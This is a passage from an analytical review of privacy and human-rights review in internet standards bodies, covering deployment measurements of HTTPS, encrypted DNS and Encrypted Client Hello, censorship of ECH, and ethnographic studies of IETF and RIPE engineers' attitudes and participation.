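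Forum shifting did less damage to TLS 1.3 than one might expect, seemingly because nobody had to use ETSI's variant and people browsing the web had no reason to want it. Phone companies, by contrast, had a legal duty to support wiretapping, so they needed a specification from somewhere. An alternative standard most threatens a standards body's commitment to values such as privacy when a law or a large customer forces companies to adopt it.

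Some losing parties can also change forums more easily than others. Data-centre operators who lost at the IETF could get a specification from ETSI within months. The EFF could resign from W3C, but it could not take its proposed promise to a friendlier body, because the promise mattered only if the studios and browser makers in W3C signed it. Advocates who lose usually have to go to a parliament or a court, which takes much longer. The idea behind Do Not Track was first legally enforced about twelve years after the Federal Trade Commission endorsed it.

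Most of this evidence supports the sceptics of values review. In three of the cases, companies with a commercial reason to resist got what they wanted in their products for many years, whatever the standard said. TLS 1.3 is the strongest counterexample, because its protection stayed in both the standard and the products despite organised opposition. But powerful companies also supported it, so it does not show that a standards body can protect users when the whole industry objects.

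### Why five cases prove little

Like the individual reviews, these disputes are not a representative sample. Protections that suit the companies that have to build them seldom cause disputes, so these cases probably make commercial resistance look more common than it is. They also overrepresent the web and the United States.

The three factors are hard to separate with so few cases. Where companies disliked a protection, the law usually did not require it, so the failure could be due to the companies, the law or both. Only Global Privacy Control combines reluctant companies with a supportive law. None of the cases has willing companies and a law that forbids the protection, though such a case would be the most useful contrast.

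The verdict also depends on the date of assessment. The cookie case would have looked like a complete failure in 2001, but in 2020, after Safari's change, it looked more like a success that had taken 23 years. It is unclear how much the 1997 standard contributed to that success. Van Kesteren and Hofmann write that earlier specifications allowed and encouraged browsers to restrict cookies, but Apple had its own commercial reasons to sell privacy and might have blocked them even if the IETF had never mentioned the subject.

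## Measurements of what networks and browsers do after publication

Users can check in a browser's settings whether it accepts third-party cookies, but many other protections aren't visible to them, so researchers have to count what browsers, phones and servers send. These counts are the main evidence on deployment, though each covers only the traffic or devices the researchers could observe.

### Encrypted web pages

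When a browser loads a page over HTTPS, it encrypts the exchange with TLS, so an internet provider can't read or alter the page. For more than a decade, Google has published the share of Chrome's page loads that use HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to about 95–99% around 2020 and has changed little since.

Two other counts give similar results. HTTP Archive's *Security* uses a crawler that visits home pages. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites.

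| | What it counts | Share using HTTPS | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | Page loads in Chrome on Windows, 2025 | 95% | Other browsers, and apps |
| HTTP Archive | Home pages in their mobile version, 2025 | 97.3% | How many people visit each site |
| TechnologyChecker | Requests that reach Cloudflare, June–July 2026 | 98.6% from people, 87.8% from bots | Sites that do not use Cloudflare |

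Most of Chrome's remaining unencrypted page loads go to private sites, such as a home router's settings page or a company's internal pages. If Google leaves out private sites, the encrypted share of page loads on Linux rises from 84% to nearly 97%.

TLS 1.3 has spread less far. In February 2025, Niere, Lange and colleagues used a computer on Germany's research network to test the servers on a list of the million most popular sites (*Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention*, 2025). They found that 640,694 of them, or about 64%, supported TLS 1.3. The share of traffic that uses the protocol is probably higher, because the busiest sites tend to upgrade early and the count weights all sites equally.

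Because TLS 1.3 requires forward secrecy, a website that upgrades for speed also protects its visitors' recorded traffic from being decrypted if its private key is later stolen. The requirement that the banks fought over therefore protects visitors even when website owners never thought about it. But many servers already offered forward secrecy under TLS 1.2, so the requirement added less protection than the 64% figure suggests.

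Even a careful count can be misleading. HTTP Archive found 20% fewer requests with forward secrecy than a year earlier, although more sites were using TLS 1.3. The likely explanation is that the count left out QUIC, a newer transport protocol with the same encryption built in. Sites that moved to QUIC would have kept forward secrecy but no longer been counted.

### Permanent numbers in IPv6 addresses

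Every Wi-Fi or network card has a factory-assigned number, the MAC address, which normally stays within the local network. But one early method of building an IPv6 address copied the MAC address into it, so every website a laptop visited also received the number. In 2001 the IETF published privacy extensions that let devices use random, temporary addresses instead.

*WikIPedia* (Rye and Levin, 2025) used the edit archives of Wikipedia and its sister sites to track how often devices' IPv6 addresses contained a MAC address. The sites used to publish the internet address of anyone who edited a page without logging in, and the archives preserve those edits. Rye and Levin extracted 19.3 million IPv6 addresses from November 2003 to December 2024. The weekly share that contained a MAC address fell from a peak of about 15% to below 1% between 2017 and 2023, then rose to nearly 3% by December 2024.

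More than half of the embedded MAC addresses (56%) did not match any registered manufacturer. This suggests that some devices generated a random MAC address to protect their owners' privacy and then copied it into an IPv6 address by the old method. Such an address does not reveal the phone's manufacturer, but phones commonly keep the same random MAC address on a given Wi-Fi network, so a website could still tell one phone from the others in a household, even after its owner deleted all cookies. A reviewer who looked at only the Wi-Fi feature or only the IPv6 one would have had trouble noticing this problem.

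People who edit Wikipedia without an account are an unusual group. About half of the addresses come from the English edition, and China blocks the site. The archive also contains hardly any routers or smart-home devices, where earlier research found many embedded MAC addresses. The share of devices with an embedded MAC address is probably higher than 3%, because the archive counts addresses instead of devices, and a laptop that changes its address every day can appear many times.

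### Random Wi-Fi addresses

According to Rye and Levin, Android and iOS now use a separate random MAC address for most Wi-Fi networks, which is what the privacy researcher in the hotel example suggested.

Phones also send out "probe requests" to find networks before they join one, and anyone nearby can record these. Apple and Microsoft began randomising the MAC address in these requests before the IEEE, the engineering association that writes Wi-Fi standards, had addressed the problem in them, according to *Can Machine Learning Break Wi-Fi Privacy?* (2026). As a result, phones differ in when and how they change the address, according to *MAC Address De-Randomization Using Multi-Channel Sniffers and Two-Stage Clustering* (2024).

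A phone can be tracked even when it uses random addresses, because each probe request also lists technical features that the device supports. The list differs between models and can link several random addresses to one phone. *Persistent Device Identity for Network Access Control* (2026) cites a 2024 system called Bleach that matched random addresses to devices with up to 99% accuracy. *Compact Probe Request Fingerprinting with Asymmetric Pairwise Boosting* (Baccichet, Palmese and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that cuts the storage needed to fingerprint devices this way to about a hundredth.

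The 99% figure is a best case. A tracker would probably do worse in a crowded station than in a laboratory, because accuracy falls when many devices are present. It might also lose a phone after a software update, which can change the phone's fingerprint. The experiments measure what a determined observer could do, but not how many shops or hotels try to track phones this way.

Some network operators want to be able to identify devices over the long term again. *Persistent Device Identity* rejects fingerprinting for company networks, partly because fingerprinting defeats a privacy protection and may break European law. It proposes giving each device a stable identity through the system that checks logins. This is easier to defend for an office laptop than for a hotel guest's device.

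### Encrypted DNS

HTTPS leaves the name of the site exposed in the DNS lookup unless the browser also uses DNS over HTTPS. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Chrome has used DNS over HTTPS by default since May 2020 if the user's existing DNS server supports it, whereas Firefox turns it on by default in certain regions and uses Cloudflare to answer the lookups.

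Chrome and Firefox follow the same standard but differ in who ends up holding the records of users' lookups. Chrome keeps using the company that already answered them, while Firefox may send them to Cloudflare, an American company, instead of the local internet provider. Firefox's approach protects users from a provider that sells browsing records or obeys a censor, but they must now trust Cloudflare, which many of them have never heard of.

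Outsiders cannot easily count encrypted DNS lookups, since DNS over HTTPS makes them look like other web traffic. The companies that send or answer the lookups have the best figures. Researchers have had more success measuring how concentrated DNS traffic is. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) summarises a study by Moura and others, which found that a few cloud companies handled a disproportionate share of DNS queries worldwide. Encryption may have added to this concentration, but people also choose large DNS services for speed, and some internet providers pass their customers' lookups to these services.

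*ODoQ* (2025) describes a way to limit what the DNS company learns. The browser sends its encrypted lookup through a proxy, which can see who sent it but can't read it. The DNS server decrypts the lookup and sees only that it came from the proxy. The protection depends on the two operators not sharing their records.

### Encrypted Client Hello

The site's name leaks again when the browser connects. Many websites share one server, so the browser's opening TLS message has to name the one it wants, and it does so without encryption. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which the IETF published as RFC 9849 in March 2026, hides the name as follows:

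1. The website's operator publishes an encryption key in the domain name system.
2. The browser fetches the key, preferably through encrypted DNS, because an unencrypted lookup would reveal the name anyway.
3. The browser encrypts its real opening message and puts it inside an outer message, which carries a harmless name that many sites share.
4. The server decrypts the inner message and connects the browser to the right site.

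If a site has no key, Chrome and Firefox put random data where the encrypted message would go. A censor who blocked every opening message containing this data would therefore block nearly everything those browsers send.

The largest study, *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues), scanned 13.4 million domain names between August 2024 and February 2025. By the end, 1.1 million of them (8.2%) offered ECH, and Cloudflare ran 99.99% of these. A 2023 scan of 400 million names had found only 20 valid ECH configurations. The growth came when Cloudflare turned ECH on by default for customers on its free plan in August and September 2024, about a year and a half before the IETF published the standard.

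ECH use in Firefox is much higher when counted by user than by connection. From April to September 2025, a median of 21% of users connected to at least one site with ECH on a given day. But Firefox made about 180 million real ECH connections a day and more than 60 billion with the random filler, so ECH protected only about 0.3% of these connections. Both connection counts exclude QUIC.

Hajda and colleagues also loaded 150,778 sites that offered ECH in an automated Firefox browser in July 2025. The first connection hid the site's name in 97% of cases, but for 8.9% of the sites, a later request to the same domain revealed it while the page loaded, often because the main address used ECH and a version beginning with "www" did not. Almost every page (99.7%) revealed at least one name, usually that of an advertising or analytics company. Those names do not directly identify the site, but an observer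 might be able to guess it from the combination. The test used one browser with encrypted DNS already switched on, so an ordinary user's browsing could be more exposed.

Support for ECH has widened since then. Google's *New Android network security protections* calls Android 17 the first major mobile system with broad ECH support. Notebookcheck notes that this covers only apps built for Android 17 that also use a suitable networking library, so older apps are not protected even on a new phone. Many websites are not ready for ECH either. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden warned that people who monitor networks could see who visited 350 US federal web addresses, including an FBI tip line and a crisis site for veterans (Amir 2026, *FBI tip line and veterans crisis site among 350 federal web addresses*).

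ECH works best for sites that share a large company's servers. An observer can still see the server's IP address and the outer name, so a site that has either one to itself can still be identified. The owner of a small support site for abuse victims therefore has a reason to move to Cloudflare. But Cloudflare decrypts traffic for the sites it delivers, so it can see what the local internet provider no longer can.

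*Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes how hiding the server name also affects content filters and threat detection on school and employer networks. These networks lose one more way of reading the name, which raises the conflict between the dissident and the parent again.

### How Russia, China and Iran block it

In March 2025 Niere and colleagues tested ECH from one rented server each in Russia, China and Iran. Russia discarded the opening message only when it used ECH, carried Cloudflare's shared outer name and was going to one of Cloudflare's published addresses. China and Iran did not block ECH itself, but they blocked the encrypted DNS services that Firefox offers by default, which stopped browsers from fetching ECH keys.

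Russia began this blocking in November 2024. Its media regulator cut off thousands of websites and urged their owners to stop using Cloudflare's delivery service, according to The Record's *Russia’s internet watchdog blocks thousands of websites that use Cloudflare's privacy service*. Cloudflare's dominance made the blocking easier, because one name identified almost every real ECH connection.

The design of ECH did make some difference. China had directly blocked an earlier version that encrypted only the site's name, but it did not directly block ECH. Niere and colleagues suspect this was because blocking ECH would also have stopped a great deal of ordinary traffic, the effect the random filler was meant to have. China had to rely on blocking DNS services instead, and the researchers found an unblocked address for one of them.

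The fixed outer name was a weaker choice. Under the draft, browsers "should" include it, and Cloudflare's servers refused connections without it. IETF participants had agreed that defeating censorship was not a priority for ECH. Niere and colleagues want censorship resistance to become a goal while a protocol is still being written. RFC 8280 has a heading on censorship resistance, so a reviewer who used it would at least have had a reason to ask what a government could do with one name shared by a million sites.

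One server per country is limited evidence, even though all three governments run fairly centralised systems. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) notes that censors may treat traffic differently depending on where it comes from or goes. OONI's *Measuring and Understanding ECH Deployment* (2025) presents a test that can run in many more places, because volunteers run OONI's software on their own devices. The test compares connections with real ECH, with the filler and with neither, to distinguish deliberate blocking from an ordinary fault.

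Censors also keep adapting. QUIC encrypts its opening message, but anyone watching the connection can work out the key from that message and the published standard. China has done this on a large scale since April 2024 to read site names, according to *Site names in QUIC connections and a report of forged-packet blocking* (2026). In November 2026 a user in China reported a new kind of interference with QUIC connections to x.com, though a week later nobody else had confirmed it.

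### What caused the growth in encryption

The IETF declared mass surveillance an attack in 2014, and HTTPS use in Chrome then more than doubled in about five years. The timing is not enough to credit the IETF, because Netscape had introduced HTTPS two decades earlier and several other things changed in the same period. The Snowden disclosures alarmed companies and their customers as well as engineers. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in 2015 and now supplies 52.6% of the sites in HTTP Archive's count. Browser makers began trying HTTPS first and warning users about sites without it, and HTTP Archive also credits these changes for part of the high share of HTTPS.

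A graph of total HTTPS use can't separate these causes, because they came close together and encouraged one another. Cases in which one cause changed and the others stayed much the same are more useful, and private sites are an example. The owner of a public website can get a free certificate in minutes, but a certificate for a home router is hard to get, because thousands of routers share the same address and no one owns it. HTTPS is much rarer on private sites, which suggests that easy certificates mattered a lot. The comparison is imperfect, since people who run private sites also have less to fear from attackers.

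Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) offers better evidence about defaults. Browsers were ready by late 2023, but few sites used ECH until Cloudflare turned it on. When Cloudflare had temporarily disabled it earlier, worldwide adoption fell to almost nothing. In 2022, Cloudflare turned on encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, but use grew quickly only when the main browsers did the same, and it reached 52% of TLS 1.3 traffic by November 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. In both cases, the delay ended when the last company whose cooperation was needed changed a default.

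Sceptics of values review could fairly cite this as support, since a few companies' decisions explain most of the timing. But the deployment figures can't show whether the IETF would still have drafted ECH, or drafted a less protective version, if nobody there had been asked to think about surveillance.

To measure the effect of early privacy or human rights review, researchers would have to compare drafts instead of years. They could compare reviewed and unreviewed protocols of similar age, written by companies with similar interests. For each protocol, they would record what the reviewer asked for, whether the text changed, what products do by default and what an observer can still learn. The weakness of this method is that volunteers choose which drafts to review, probably favoring those that already look dangerous or whose authors seem willing to listen.

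A standards body with more drafts than reviewers could avoid this by choosing some drafts at random for early review. Browser companies already run similar trials on products. Thompson and colleagues report that before Google decided to warn Chrome users by default about unencrypted public sites, it tried the setting on a small percentage of users and found that the median user saw less than one warning a week. A trial of reviews would have far fewer cases and take much longer. The first draft of what became ECH, for example, dates from September 2018, seven and a half years before the standard came out.

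## What interviews and fieldwork show about engineers' reactions

Three researchers have interviewed participants in standards bodies and joined their meetings and mailing lists to learn why a working group acts on one objection and ignores another. A trial of early reviews could show whether they change drafts, but not explain those reactions. The most detailed study is by Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who followed human rights advocates at the IETF from 2017 to 2020 and did 65 interviews for her Oxford thesis, *Changing Minds and Machines* (Cath-Speth, 2021). All three had also worked on privacy or human rights in organisations they studied, which gave them good access but a stake in the outcome.

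### How Cath gained access

Before she began her research, Cath had written a master's thesis about the HRPC group in 2015 and then spent a year at a human rights organisation that worked in the IETF. She was also one of the two people who wrote up RFC 8280, and she kept that role during her research because it let her follow the discussion closely without having to lead it.

In the first year, the researcher mostly observed. Later she took notes for working groups, translated documents and booked dinners, choosing jobs that gave her no say over the agenda. Existing contacts introduced her to senior engineers.

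Cath interviewed 65 people, of whom 35 worked directly on human rights and 30 came from the wider IETF. About 70% were men, 80% were white, and most came from the United States or Europe. She considers this mix broadly typical of the IETF. She started with the people who contributed most to the HRPC discussions and asked each to suggest others. New themes stopped appearing after about 50 interviews, but she continued because she worried about hearing only from strong supporters and strong opponents.

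### "Not the protocol police"

When Cath asked IETF engineers how standards relate to human rights, many said the two were unrelated. They saw protocols as a way to connect machines, and what people did with the connection as a separate matter. In *The Technology We Choose to Create*, Cath attributes this to a belief she calls "protocol non-prescriptiveness", the idea that the IETF should not tell people how to use its technology. One engineer told her approvingly that the IETF was "not the protocol police".

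Her interviewees defended the belief by appealing to connectivity, interoperability, openness and "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build something new on the internet without asking anyone. Put together, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The internet consists of separate networks, and each owner makes the rules for their own.
2. Owners follow standards because they benefit from connecting to each other.
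3. A standard is therefore advice on how to connect, and owners who ignore it only lose the benefit.
4. A human rights requirement would tell owners how to run their networks.
5. The IETF has no authority to do that, and trying would damage the voluntary cooperation that made the internet grow.

The first three steps describe the IETF fairly well. The fourth is weaker, because RFC 8280 only contains questions, and a network owner can ignore the answers as easily as any other text in an RFC. Cath also writes that the advocates did not seek changes that would fundamentally hamper permissionless innovation. Still, the engineers had some reason to expect larger demands later, because the security section began as one sentence in a style guide, and area directors can now hold up a document if that section is poor.

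The belief also favours whoever runs the network. In the hotel example, an engineer could keep the permanent serial number on the grounds that each hotel should decide what to do with it. The hotel could then track its guests, who would have no choice.

The IETF also does not apply the belief consistently. The 1997 cookie standard specified which default browser makers should set, and TLS 1.3 removed a method that banks wanted to keep. Cath's thesis explains such exceptions with the idea of "engineered innocence", in which engineers say they stay out of politics but enter public disputes when something threatens their own political commitments, especially to liberty and autonomy.

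The reaction to the Snowden disclosures fits Cath's explanation. Doty quoted an Internet-Draft in which a prominent IETF contributor told the spies, "we had a good thing / you messed it up". But a simpler explanation is that engineers see security as their job, and a tapped network is insecure. Testing the two explanations would require a threat to people's rights that engineers could fix by technical means but that did not offend their own values. If engineers ignored it, Cath's explanation would look stronger.

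### Anyone can join, but not everyone stays

Engineers often answered complaints about the IETF by pointing out that it is open to anyone with an email address and an internet connection. One interviewee described this openness less favorably, saying that anybody "with a mail address can start whining about your standard on a mailing list."

In *The Enemy is us*, a 2021 talk to network operators, Cath described a "conflation of procedural openness with cultural accessibility". The rules let everyone in, but they do not ensure that people will listen to newcomers or treat them decently. One woman she interviewed said there were "only so many times" she would accept being mistaken for someone's wife or shouted down when she raised a valid question. She added that women get plenty of this in their personal lives and she did not need it at work. Her account shows that a person with full formal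 rights to take part can still have good reason to leave, though it can't show how many people left because of such treatment.

Advocates who stayed had to adapt because, Cath found, it was hard to get a social concern into the design process if nobody could measure it, test it statistically or observe it on the network. The HRPC group translated rights into technical properties and argued from the IETF's own texts. RFC 1958, a 1996 statement of the internet's architectural principles, includes the line "connectivity is its own reward". An advocate cited it in support of "connectivity among all people", which moved the emphasis from machines to human beings.

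Cath concludes that standards rarely reflect human rights as a social issue and more often treat them as a problem of technology or communication. An advocate who learns to raise only the problems that engineers recognise may stop raising some of the worst ones, such as discrimination by the people who run a system.

Adapting didn't win the group general acceptance either. Although it followed the IRTF's procedures carefully, one engineer warned Cath that the community would find the work "didactic" and thought it could backfire by giving ammunition to the group's enemies.

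### An experiment on network operators

Cath first planned to compare the IETF with ICANN and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, but she lacked the resources. Niels ten Oever, who wrote RFC 8280 with her, provides part of that comparison. He studied RIPE, which coordinates internet numbers and addresses in Europe so that no two networks use the same ones. Network operators also discuss policies there for routing, the process by which data passes between networks.

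Ten Oever, in *Norm conflict in the governance of complex, transnational, and distributed infrastructures*, describes an experiment that lasted from September 2018 to October 2019:

1. He analysed RIPE's mailing lists and technical documents to find out which norms its members already followed.
2. He proposed that data protection and human rights should become a regular part of decisions about routing.
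3. He presented the proposal on mailing lists, at a RIPE meeting and in conversations with operators.
4. He studied their responses through interviews, emails and observation.

Ten Oever attributes the operators' resistance to a norm of voluntary interconnection, under which each operator decides independently how to connect and everyone regards more connection as good. Operators often summed up this independence as "my network, my rules". One compared the internet to a flock of birds that stays together without a leader.

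Ten Oever says four things support the existing norm against a new one: how the institutions are set up, the technology itself, economic incentives, and what he calls supranational interest. His explanation is broader than Cath's because it does not depend only on what engineers believe. RIPE has no formal power over the networks, so operators who agreed with ten Oever could not have made the others comply.

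The experiment tested only one proposal, so its result is hard to interpret. Operators may have disliked human rights in particular, or any new rule about how they run their networks. Testing a second proposal requiring as much work but not mentioning rights would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Ten Oever's dissertation, *Wired norms* (2020), extends the argument to four conflicts at the IETF, ICANN and RIPE. It concludes that this kind of governance "solely functions to increase interconnection" and resists social or legal norms that might hinder it. "Solely" is too strong, because the IETF accepted a loss of connection for the sake of privacy at least once, when it published Encrypted Client Hello more than a year after Russia began blocking connections that used it.

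The theory can also explain opposite results. In 2017 someone proposed that Africa's internet registry take resources away from governments that ordered internet shutdowns, and the proposal failed. A norm in favour of interconnection could explain the failure, because the penalty would have disconnected a government, but it could also have explained success, because a shutdown disconnects a whole population.

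Ten Oever later became more cautious. In the conference paper, he writes that his concept "explains why" internet governance has defied democratic norms. In the journal version, *Norm conflict in the governance of transnational and distributed infrastructures* (2023), he writes that it "could help explain" why internet governance has largely defied them.

### Privacy as part of the job

Nick Doty studied privacy, a value that engineers already knew. His *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards* (2020) examined how participants at the IETF and W3C thought about privacy in their work, in their own lives and on behalf of users. His main conclusion is that standards bodies need to integrate values into engineering, different kinds of expertise with one another, and technical judgement with democratic process.

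Doty's earlier interviews show how a value can become routine. One participant recalled that free lunches first attracted people to the Security Directorate, the IETF's volunteer security reviewers, and that the group then had enough momentum to continue. Another said that not everyone thinks about security, but "as soon as you don't, you get called out." Engineers need not have changed their political views to get used to a check that others would notice if they skipped it.

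Doty also pays more attention to individuals. His later paper, *Analyzing IETF Data* (2021), repeats his dissertation's finding that participants may have considerable freedom to act on their own views and expertise. Advocates therefore have reason to look for sympathetic engineers even at companies that don't share their concerns.

### From refusal to adoption

Some engineers in these studies refused outright to consider human rights. One told Cath that human rights brought to mind the ITU, and imitated a delegate there addressing "Madame chairwoman" to complain about "the gentleman from 'Slowbovia'". Many engineers likewise associated human rights with relations between governments, and feared that bringing them into the IETF's work would invite governments to supervise it.

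Others accepted the part of the demand that they could treat as privacy or security. When the IETF declared mass surveillance an attack, it used a technical definition that left motives aside. During that debate, someone asked whether protocols were political, and an engineer defended the procedure. He wrote that the text had gone through an open consensus process, and that some people thought it went too far and others not far enough, "so it's probably about right." Narrowing the demand can still protect people, since encryption helps a dissident whatever reason the IETF gives for it. But it doesn't help someone whose complaint is about discrimination or the lack of an appeal.

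A third reaction was to welcome human rights as a research topic but not as a source of binding requirements. HRPC meetings often drew up to 120 people, and one of the group's chairs spoke at an IETF plenary in March 2017. The 2003 proposal for public policy assessments had received far less attention. But when Cath wrote her article, only a few RFCs had a human rights section. One engineer told her that people generally agreed human rights are important, but that the subject became controversial when it meant "putting restrictions on the daily practices" of the organisations involved. Participants in the verification code dispute likewise stressed that human rights reviews had no special status.

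Engineers who already shared the HRPC group's aim adopted its work most readily. One of the group's three founders was a long-standing IETF engineer with a background in communication rights, and many of its other participants were also active in the IETF. They could help with technical arguments, but their support does not show that the group persuaded anybody. Some sympathisers doubted that they could persuade their colleagues. One engineer liked the idea of treating parts of a network as associations of people, but predicted that "that kind of language just won't carry weight here."

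The human rights section of RFC 8492 fits none of these categories. The RFC, published in February 2019, describes a way to secure connections with a password. Its human rights section calls self-protection the most fundamental human right, gives "the right to keep and bear arms" as an example, and presents the protocol as a weapon against criminals, governments and lawyers. Cath describes this as a subversion of what the advocates had intended, although anyone who measured success by counting RFCs with human rights sections would include it.

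### Where the three researchers agree and differ

| | Cath | Ten Oever | Doty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value studied | Human rights | Human rights and data protection | Privacy and security |
| Where | IETF | RIPE, and in the dissertation also the IETF and ICANN | IETF and W3C |
| What mainly decides the outcome | Whether engineers think a value tells others how to use their technology | Whether a norm might hamper interconnection | Whether the value becomes part of engineering work |
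| The researcher's own part | Co-wrote RFC 8280 | Co-wrote RFC 8280 and led digital work at ARTICLE 19 | Helped organise W3C's privacy reviewers and co-edited a Do Not Track document |

All three studies find that engineers are more receptive to a new value when it fits how they already see their job, as Cath and Floridi's earlier interviews suggested.

Cath, ten Oever and Doty disagree about the obstacles. Cath thinks the main one is culture, which people could change. She rejects Mueller and Badiei's view that human rights advocacy at the IETF is futile, and argues that the IETF has considered social and political questions throughout its history. Ten Oever sees a system designed for a narrow purpose, which suggests that pressure would have to come from outside. Doty looks for better working practices within the standards bodies and is the most hopeful of the three.

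Part of this difference probably comes from Doty and Cath studying different values. Privacy overlaps with security, for which the IETF already had rules and reviewers, so Doty was studying an easier case. His results are a poor guide to how engineers would react to a demand for non-discrimination, and Cath's may be too pessimistic about privacy.

### Reasons and causes

The reason a person gives in an interview may not be what caused the decision. An engineer whose employer profits from tracking could sincerely believe that standards should not prescribe how people use technology. One of Cath's interviewees, an engineer talking about QUIC, offered a commercial explanation: "Connectivity is about money. Money and leverage." Google presented QUIC as an improvement for everyone, but it also benefited Google financially.

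Following engineers as they change jobs is one way to separate the influence of their beliefs from that of their employers' interests. Doty proposed combining email addresses, attendance records and authorship data to trace how participants move between organisations. If engineers commonly dropped the argument about non-prescription after joining a company that sells privacy, their employers would appear to matter more than their beliefs. If they kept making it, that would support Cath's explanation.

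Engineers may also refuse a human rights review because they have correctly judged that it will achieve little. Mueller and Badiei, who do not share the IETF's culture, reached a similar conclusion. Cath shows convincingly that engineers hold the non-prescriptive view, but explaining where that view comes from does not show that it is false.

The way she collected her material may also have made resistance look stronger than it was. On mailing lists, she deliberately asked provocative questions because they got quick replies. After she spoke to RIPE in 2016, another scholar passed on a network operator's comment that a "young female anthropologist pushes all the wrong buttons". She took such irritation as a sign that she was asking the right questions. It may have been, but people also get irritated by questions they consider unfair. Mailing lists add a further bias because a researcher can't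 see the people who read quietly and agree.

The three bodies of work are not independent. In her acknowledgements, Cath describes ten Oever as a former boss and close friend, and also thanks Doty. According to RIPE's short profile *Niels ten Oever*, he set up and raised the money for the ARTICLE 19 programme that covered the IETF. Agreement between these researchers should therefore count for less than agreement between strangers. Cath is open about wanting change, and writes that she set out to challenge her participants' views as well as describe them.

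Their involvement also had advantages. People who had worked beside Cath for years probably told her things they would not have told a visitor, and she could follow technical arguments that an outsider would have missed. The public emails in the verification code dispute also support her main finding. James Gould made the same argument as her interviewees, outside any interview, when he called the checking of registrants a "local matter" outside his draft.

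The manuscript of her article calls the non-prescriptive view a barrier to addressing human rights "through standardization". The abstract of the published version, *The technology we choose to create*, limits this claim to addressing them through "direct civil society engagement" in standards bodies. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because she followed advocates who joined the IETF and not, for example, regulators or customers who put pressure on companies.

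### How engineers replied, and what has changed

Some IETF participants answered criticism of their manners by saying that bluntness gets the work done. According to Cath's 2020 Hackcurio article, *What's Wrong with Loud Men Talking Loudly?*, the IETF's own guide warned newcomers that people could be "surprisingly direct, sometimes verging on rude". The defence has some merit, since a polite group that lets a security flaw through has failed its users, but a reviewer can be direct about a flaw without shouting at the draft's author.

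Others dismissed Cath's research as "anecdotal" or "not scientific enough" because she had not used quantitative methods. Those methods are the right way to measure how common an attitude is, but they are much less useful for learning how engineers justify it.

Some engineers agreed there was a problem. At a meeting in 2018, a speaker asked participants to consider where and how they directed their passion. Cath credits the IETF with good-faith attempts at reform, but she thought these had achieved too little by 2020 because the new procedures mostly dealt with bad behaviour after it had happened. In August that year, an argument about whether to stop using terms such as "master/slave" in technical documents became so heated that the IETF's chair muted the discussion. The chair was not sure this had been done before on the main mailing list. The muting may show how bad the arguments still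 were, or that the leadership had become more willing to stop them.

Evidence about the years since then is much thinner. The HRPC group continued after the fieldwork and published its revised guidelines in 2024. The IRTF also has a research group that studies how standards bodies work. *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Castro, Yanagida and McQuistin, 2026), a draft written for that group, covers what researchers can measure and the ethical and interpretive problems involved. This suggests that some participants now take the study of their own institution seriously, though mailing list statistics alone won't show whether a newcomer feels able to speak. Cath's thesis includes her interview prompts, so another researcher could put the same questions to current participants.

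## Who takes part in internet and AI standards, and what it costs

The IETF's figures for 2025 support Cath's impression that most participants are men and most come from the United States or Europe. People often have to keep raising a privacy or human rights objection for years, so the objections a committee hears depend partly on who can afford to keep participating.

### Participants at the IETF

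The IETF counted 8,590 participants in 2025, identifying people by email address. The count includes anyone who posted to a mailing list (4,457 people), wrote an Internet-Draft (3,112) or registered for a meeting. The IETF's three meetings that year drew 4,662 registrations, 43% of them remote, with each person counted once per meeting they registered for. The IETF (2026) recorded 1,224 participants on site and 555 online at its Vienna meeting in July 2026.

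What is known about these people comes from a voluntary survey:

| | Share of respondents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sector | Business 53.3%, academia 22.2%, civil society 9.2%, government 8.3% |
| Region | Europe 40.6%, North America 35.9%, Asia 11.2%, Africa 3.2%, Latin America 3.1%, Oceania 2.7%, Middle East 1.3% |
| Gender | Men 80.6%, women 9.3%, non-binary 1.3% |

The remaining respondents gave no answer or, in the case of sector, chose none of the categories.

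The shares are rough. The IETF (2026) sent the survey to about 50,000 subscribed addresses, and only about 3% answered. Its summary gives the number of respondents as more than 1,700 in one place and 1,480 in another. It also gives the share of corporate employees in the community as 63.65%, ten percentage points above the table's figure for business, perhaps because the two figures come from different questions.

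The 9.2% figure for civil society probably overstates its part in writing standards, because the survey also went to people who only read the mailing lists. Authorship is a better guide, though still a weak one, since anyone can submit a draft. In 2025, participants submitted 3,274 drafts and the IETF published 208 RFCs. To measure influence, a researcher would have to trace whose wording survived and then find out who employed those people. The public record makes the first step possible for the verification code extension, and Doty's proposal for following participants as they change employers would help with the second.

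Women's share of regular participants rose from 5.4% in the 2024 survey to 9.8% in 2025. Some of that rise could be chance because so few women answered, but women also made up a larger share of newcomers than of regulars. In the IETF's 2024 survey, women gave lower ratings than men for being treated the same as others, being able to share their views and feeling part of the community. Their ratings of how working groups treated them did not differ from men's. That seems at odds with the accounts Cath heard, although a woman who had left after being shouted down would be unlikely to answer an IETF survey.

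The same problem affects the survey's most positive results. Regular participants rated their ability to share their views at 4.55 out of 5 and the value others placed on their contributions at 4.28, but people who found they were ignored had less reason to become regular participants. Newcomers were much less satisfied, especially with the time it takes to read everything.

IETF participants are supposed to speak for themselves and not for their employers. Survey respondents gave the statement that participants do this a score of 3.39, the lowest of any statement about working groups for the fourth year in a row. But they agreed fairly strongly that the groups reach rough consensus and deal with reasonable technical concerns. Both can be true, because an engineer who argues for an employer's design may still have to answer every technical objection to it.

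### Fees, travel and waivers

Joining an IETF mailing list is free. People who registered for the Vienna meeting by 1 June paid $950 for a week on site ($1,140 with Austrian tax) or $270 for a week online. The on-site price then rose to $1,180 before tax, and the IETF had proposed $1,300 for the latest registrations. Full-time students paid $165 on site.

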